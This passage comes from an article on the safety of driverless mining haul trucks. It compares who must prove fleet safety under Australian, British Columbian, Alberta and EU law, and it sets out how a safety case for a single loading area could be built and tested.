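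*Luck Stone, Caterpillar expand supply partnership* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Caterpillar will automate two fleets of its 775 trucks, a model never automated before, at the American stone producer Luck Stone's Boscobel and Bealeton plants. *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Heidelberg Materials has ordered a driverless system from the Swedish manufacturer Epiroc. Epiroc's system also runs the trucks at Roy Hill, but that is a large iron ore mine. Neither order is evidence of safety in itself. For people at these quarries, it matters more whether anyone will work in the haul area, who will update the map as the face moves, and whether the companies will publish hours and incidents alongside tonnages.

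The sites with more published detail differ a good deal in how they treat people:

| Site | Are people excluded? | Map and position | Public safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese projects such as Naruse Dam | Yes, from the unmanned area | Marked areas, with satellite positioning as one way to track machines | Safety measures and a check that contractors follow the rules |
| Volvo's Electric Site | No, people drove the loader and excavator | Predefined routes, with loading points set from the loader's cab | Hazard analyses and simulations |
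| SafeAI's proving ground | Partly, with a staffed loader and light vehicle allowed | Mapped area with a virtual boundary | Method and requirements |

None of this evidence includes an injury or near-miss rate that a contractor could compare with ordinary construction. The Electric Site comes closest to construction site conditions because people worked beside the haulers every day, but it was a research project at one quarry.

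Komatsu and the self-driving software company TIER IV are developing driverless systems for three dump truck models and aim to start using them at quarries and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026). If the companies start in quarries, they could count how often each truck meets a person or staffed vehicle and how often it responds too late. A contractor could then adjust those figures for a busier site, which isn't possible with a figure for tonnes hauled.

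## Who must show that a fleet is safe?

Nobody has to produce such figures unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them, and laws differ on who must show that a fleet is safe. Australian law puts most of the burden on the mine operator. British Columbia also requires the operator to submit a plan before the trucks start. In the European Union, the manufacturer must show that a machine meets the legal requirements before selling it.

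| Place | Who has to show safety | Main evidence | When an outsider usually checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, New South Wales, Queensland | Mine operator | Risk assessments and management plans | At an inspection or after an incident |
| British Columbia | Mine manager | Project plan and a certificate for the equipment | Before use |
| Alberta | Employer | Compliance with ISO 17757:2019 | At an inspection or after an incident |
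| European Union | Manufacturer | Technical file and declaration of conformity | Before sale for some machines, otherwise later |

### General duties in Australia

Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 requires a mine operator to remove risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and to minimise the rest. Codes of practice explain how. According to the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, a mine may use another method if it is at least as safe, but a court can treat an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. A mine that ignored the code would therefore have to justify that decision after an accident.

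The Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia wrote the state's 2015 code for autonomous mining under a different system, to help mines meet a 1994 law's approval requirements for a project management plan. *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, an entry in ABLIS, a government directory for businesses, now lists the code under the 2020 Act. According to WorkSafe WA (2025), the code does not apply to remote operations centres, even though some controllers work in Perth, far from their trucks. The operator's general duty still covers these controllers' work.

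The road and traffic code of August 2026 applies to the roads that driverless fleets use, although it has no chapter on those fleets. It treats roads and other areas where mobile machines operate as a principal mining hazard, one that could kill several people, so the mine must have a specific plan for managing it. If procedures for a new machine don't exist or are inadequate, the operator must assess the tasks and manage the change. The operator must also consult workers directly affected by a safety matter. For a driverless fleet, those workers should include the water cart and dozer drivers as well as the control room staff.

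New South Wales also gives the operator the primary duty. Under the NSW Resources Regulator's 2020 guideline, automation must not increase the risk to workers, whatever the reason for introducing it. This test could be hard to meet. At Jimblebar, injuries to truck drivers and technicians fell sharply, but encounters with clean-up machines rose. If the test applies to each group of workers, a mine with those results would have to reduce the danger to its dozer operators even if total injuries had fallen.

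The guideline also lists incidents that mines must report, including any loss of control of heavy earthmoving machinery operating autonomously. A slide on an empty ramp would count, so the regulator should get a better record than if mines reported only injuries.

Queensland has separate safety laws for coal mines and other mines, but both require the operator to manage risk through a safety and health management system.

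General duties suit mines because a pit changes faster than any regulator could approve each change. But an inspector might not examine the mine's reasoning until after a collision. At Wilpinjong, the regulator published its criticism of the mine's risk assessment only after the collision.

### Approval before the trucks start

British Columbia introduced its rules for driverless machines in 2022 (Government of British Columbia, *Historical Health, Safety and Reclamation Codes*). Under the June 2026 code, the mine manager must send the chief inspector a plan by a qualified professional (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The plan must include a risk assessment, the system's limitations, a commissioning plan, a process for investigating failures, and a plan for how staffed machines and people will interact with the driverless ones. The mine's health and safety committee must have a chance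 to comment first. An accredited organisation must certify that the equipment meets an acceptable standard.

The mine needs the chief inspector's confirmation before it starts, and again before any material change. The Government of British Columbia's *Emerging Technology Implementation* (2024) gives examples of material changes, such as changing the system builder or allowing staffed machines into a previously separate zone. A larger fleet may not need a new plan if the original covered the hazards. This exception needs care because Wilpinjong's fleet grew without a review of its controls, and extra trucks can overload a controller.

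The guidance does not expect proprietary details in the plan. That protects suppliers' designs, but if a supplier treats its detector's miss rate as proprietary, the inspector has to judge the plan without one of the most important numbers.

Some of the code's requirements leave much less to judgement. A fully loaded truck with a gross weight above 45 tonnes must stop within 84 metres of applying the brakes at 40 km/h on a 10 per cent downhill slope. That is a deceleration of about 0.73 m/s², less than the lower braking rate used earlier to calculate stopping distances. A truck could meet this requirement and still need 22 metres more to brake than calculated at that rate, so a mine should set its detection range from its own brake tests. A qualified person must also examine each driverless machine at least every 24 operating hours, because it has no driver to check it before a shift.

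The plan requirement does not cover ordinary remote control, which has separate rules. In December 2023, a remote-controlled machine struck and killed its operator underground, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Remote-Controlled Mobile Equipment in Mines* (2025). An approval system that covers only autonomous machines can miss remote-controlled ones that are just as dangerous to the people beside them.

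It is less clear that Alberta requires prior approval. The lawyers Longe, Pacheco and See-Fernandez write in *Are your mining operations automated?* (2026) that companies there need approval from a provincial director. But the autonomous equipment rule in the Government of Alberta's *Occupational Health and Safety Code* (2021) only requires the employer to ensure that the machines meet ISO 17757:2019. The Government of Alberta's *Open Approval for Section 573 of Alberta Occupational Health and Safety Code* (2022) records that the code still required a director to approve rubber-tyred machines above 32 tonnes in 2022. The province has since repealed that section, and the lawyers may have been referring to it.

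The United States seems to have no federal approval process for driverless haul trucks at surface mines. In December 2023, MSHA issued a rule that requires mines to write a safety programme for surface mobile equipment but does not require them to submit it for approval. Chinese requirements matter more, since China has most of the trucks. Official policy there has set targets for automating mines, but these measure adoption and do not show that anyone has tested the trucks. A mine elsewhere that buys a Chinese truck should ask for the test evidence rather than assume that a regulator has checked it.

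### Conformity before sale in Europe

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Machines that reach the market before then come under the old directive, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, so quarries will use machines covered by each set of rules for years.

The Regulation adopted in 2023 has specific requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. The machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both. An enclosed zone is poorly suited to a mixed loading area, where people work alongside the machines, so the manufacturer of a truck for such an area would probably have to rely on detection.

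A person supervising the machine may restart it remotely only if they can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. This would stop a controller from allowing a truck to reverse without knowing what was behind it.

The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A detector that keeps learning at the quarry is clearly covered, but a manufacturer might argue that one that stopped learning before sale is not, because its behaviour no longer evolves, even though both can miss a person behind the truck in the same way.

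EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machine with an anti-collision device or a vision system that detects people could have come under both machinery law and the EU's AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that a 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so that AI requirements apply to machines through machinery law.

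The testing company Intertek points out in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the January 2027 date has not moved, although the detailed AI requirements are still to come. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science. A supplier selling a truck in February 2027 may therefore have to justify a person detector that uses machine learning before anyone has settled what the justification should contain.

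Product law requires the manufacturer to produce evidence of safety while it can still change the design. But the manufacturer doesn't know where a quarry operator will put the meal room or how often fitters will walk to the crusher, so the operator's duties as an employer are still necessary.

### What the builder has to tell the operator

The system builder designs and supplies the driverless system, and the system operator runs it at the mine. Each has legal duties, and a contract can't transfer all of them to the other. *WA safety update*, by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, describes a road haulage case in Western Australia in which four companies, each with its own duty of care, were fined a total of $1.32 million after a fatal load restraint failure. After a fatal collision, a mine probably couldn't escape responsibility by showing that the supplier wrote the software.

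The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) recommends that the supplier and the operator each prepare a safety case. The supplier's case covers the product in general use, including its software requirements and validation. The operator's case covers the particular mine, including the design of its zone, its training and whether the operator has dealt with the supplier's constraints. The operator depends on the supplier for much of this evidence.

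The supplier therefore needs to describe the remaining risks precisely. Suppose tests show that a truck often misses people less than 5 metres behind it. If the manual includes that distance and the test conditions, the mine can keep people out of that area or add another sensor. A general instruction to workers to "maintain awareness" is almost useless. Australian law already requires manufacturers and suppliers to provide test results and the conditions for safe use, so a mine has good grounds to insist on them.

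A third company, the integrator, may connect one firm's trucks to another's control system. The guideline warns that the integrator can become falsely confident because normal operation is easier to understand than errors and new kinds of failure. Under the EU Regulation, a quarry that fits a driverless kit to an old truck could take on the manufacturer's obligations if the original manufacturer had not planned for the change and the change creates a new hazard that needs extra protection.

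### Testing the next software update

When a supplier changes a fleet's software, the operator's evidence that the fleet is safe can immediately become out of date. The less the supplier discloses about the change, the more the mine has to test.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends that suppliers provide each update with release notes listing fixes, known problems and workarounds, as well as test cases and a checklist to complete before the update goes into use. The system should also let the mine return to the previous version. A supplier can test new versions at its own proving ground, with the mine's staff present where appropriate.

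Sharing the work would save a lot of time. Suppose 20 mines each spend three days a month testing a new update. Together they spend 720 days a year, much of it repeating the same tests. If the supplier spends three days on the common tests for each update and publishes the results, and each mine then needs half a day to test its own roads and loading areas, the total falls to 156 days a year.

Learned detectors make this harder. If a supplier retrains its detector every month, testing each version in 3,000 staged encounters would require 36,000 a year. No mine could stage that many, and a supplier would struggle to. The supplier could release new detectors less often, or reuse part of the old evidence if it can show why the change doesn't affect that part. If the supplier won't explain what changed, the mine should keep the old version unless that version has a known safety or security fault.

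### The person who enters the command

British Columbia holds a driver directly responsible for operating a machine safely. For driverless machines, its code gives a similar duty to anyone who "enters commands or inputs information" into the system. They must do so in a way that ensures safe operation and lets the system keep full control of the machine.

This seems to cover the controller, the builder who draws a lane and the excavator operator who presses "come-in". That makes sense because any of them can send a truck into danger without driving it. The person who entered the wrong drill boundary in May 2018 would be an obvious example.

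But under the rule, the person with the least information can also get the blame. In the near miss of December 2019, staff could hardly have ensured safety when the system didn't show them that deactivating a light vehicle would release two trucks. An inspector should ask what the screen showed before asking who gave the command. When the display was the problem, the duties of the manager and the supplier should count for more.

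The rule is also harder to apply when the person works remotely. The province's guidance excludes remote operations centres from its emerging-technology requirements, but the rule on commands is in a different part of the code and does not restrict where the person sits.

### A safety case for one loading area

The manufacturer, the operator and the regulator each hold part of the evidence, and a safety case can bring it together. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for building one. Like AMLAS, it comes from the University of York, but it covers the whole machine and its surroundings. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification.

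SACE divides the main claim into two parts. The machine must be safe in its defined operating conditions, and it must remain safe if it leaves them. The team therefore has to describe those conditions in enough detail to spot hazards. In one of York's examples, a team that lists only "doors" in its description of an office could overlook that lidar may not detect a translucent one. Similarly, a team that lists only "people" in a mine could overlook someone crouching or climbing a ladder.

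For a loading area, the main claim could be that a driverless truck reverses to the excavator only when the operator is seated and ready and nobody else is in the reversing area. The operating conditions might be:

- trucks load on one side and reverse at no more than 5 km/h;
- the dozer works only on the closed side;
- someone has surveyed the area since the last change to the ground;
- radio, positioning and rear sensors are all working;
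- dust does not hide a test target behind the truck.

Several smaller claims then support the main one:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A truck needs a new "come-in" command after a lost connection | Supplier's design analysis and site tests with the connection cut | One movement without a new command |
| An empty seat cancels the command | Tests with the operator standing up and with a bag on the seat | One failed weekly test |
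| The dozer and trucks never use the same side | Position logs and a week of observation | One shift in which they share a side |
| The truck stops for a person behind it | Staged tests at night, in dust and with the person crouching | One missed person, or new software until someone repeats the tests |
| The truck stays stopped outside the operating conditions | Tests with radio, positioning and each sensor switched off | One restart without confirmation |

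If the mine withdraws any of these claims, trucks stop reversing to that excavator until someone has investigated and fixed the problem. The rest of the fleet can keep working.

Setting out the argument also shows where the evidence is weak. Suppose the mine cuts the connection 300 times and no truck moves without a new command. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. In the earlier example, about seven outages a year happened while an operator was out of the cab and a released truck was waiting. A 1 per cent failure rate would mean one dangerous movement in 14 years at that excavator, or one every 17 months at a mine with ten. The site tests are useful, but the mine also needs the supplier's proof that a permission always ends when the connection is lost.

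The same case could serve several legal purposes. The supplier's tests could support its European declaration, and the operating conditions and the rules for the dozer could go into a British Columbian plan. In Australia, the operator could use the argument to explain why it considered further controls impracticable.

SACE covers only assurance activities before a machine enters service. It deals with one autonomous system at a time and assumes that someone has already decided what counts as "sufficiently safe". A mine also has to monitor its trucks during operation and analyse how they affect each other, which would cover hazards like the head-on collision in the SUCCESS simulation.

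### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that companies can produce impressive ones without making anything safer. The best-known example is the safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

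The same could easily happen at a mine. A supplier wants to sell trucks and the mine has already spent millions on them, so both have reasons to look for evidence that supports the claim. They may hand the work to a consultant who has never watched a dozer clean up beside the excavator. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety similarly warns that traffic plans do not reduce risk on their own.

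Supporters of safety cases reply that a mine without one still relies on the same assumptions, but nobody has written them down for others to challenge. That is a fair point, but it justifies a safety case only if the case makes claims that can be proved wrong. If the Goonyella operator's mine had written that a truck would never move after an outage without a new command, one test with the cable unplugged could have disproved it.

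The withdrawal conditions therefore matter more than the length of the document. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends generating safety indicators automatically where possible, so that they don't depend on someone noticing and reporting an event. The control system could close the loading side as soon as it records a movement without a command. People will still be tempted to relax a condition that keeps stopping production, so someone outside the production team should approve any change to it.

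An inspector with only an hour could skip most of the document and ask when the mine last withdrew a claim. If it has never withdrawn one in several years of work, the inspector should make sure everyone is well clear, cut the connection at one excavator and see what the truck does.
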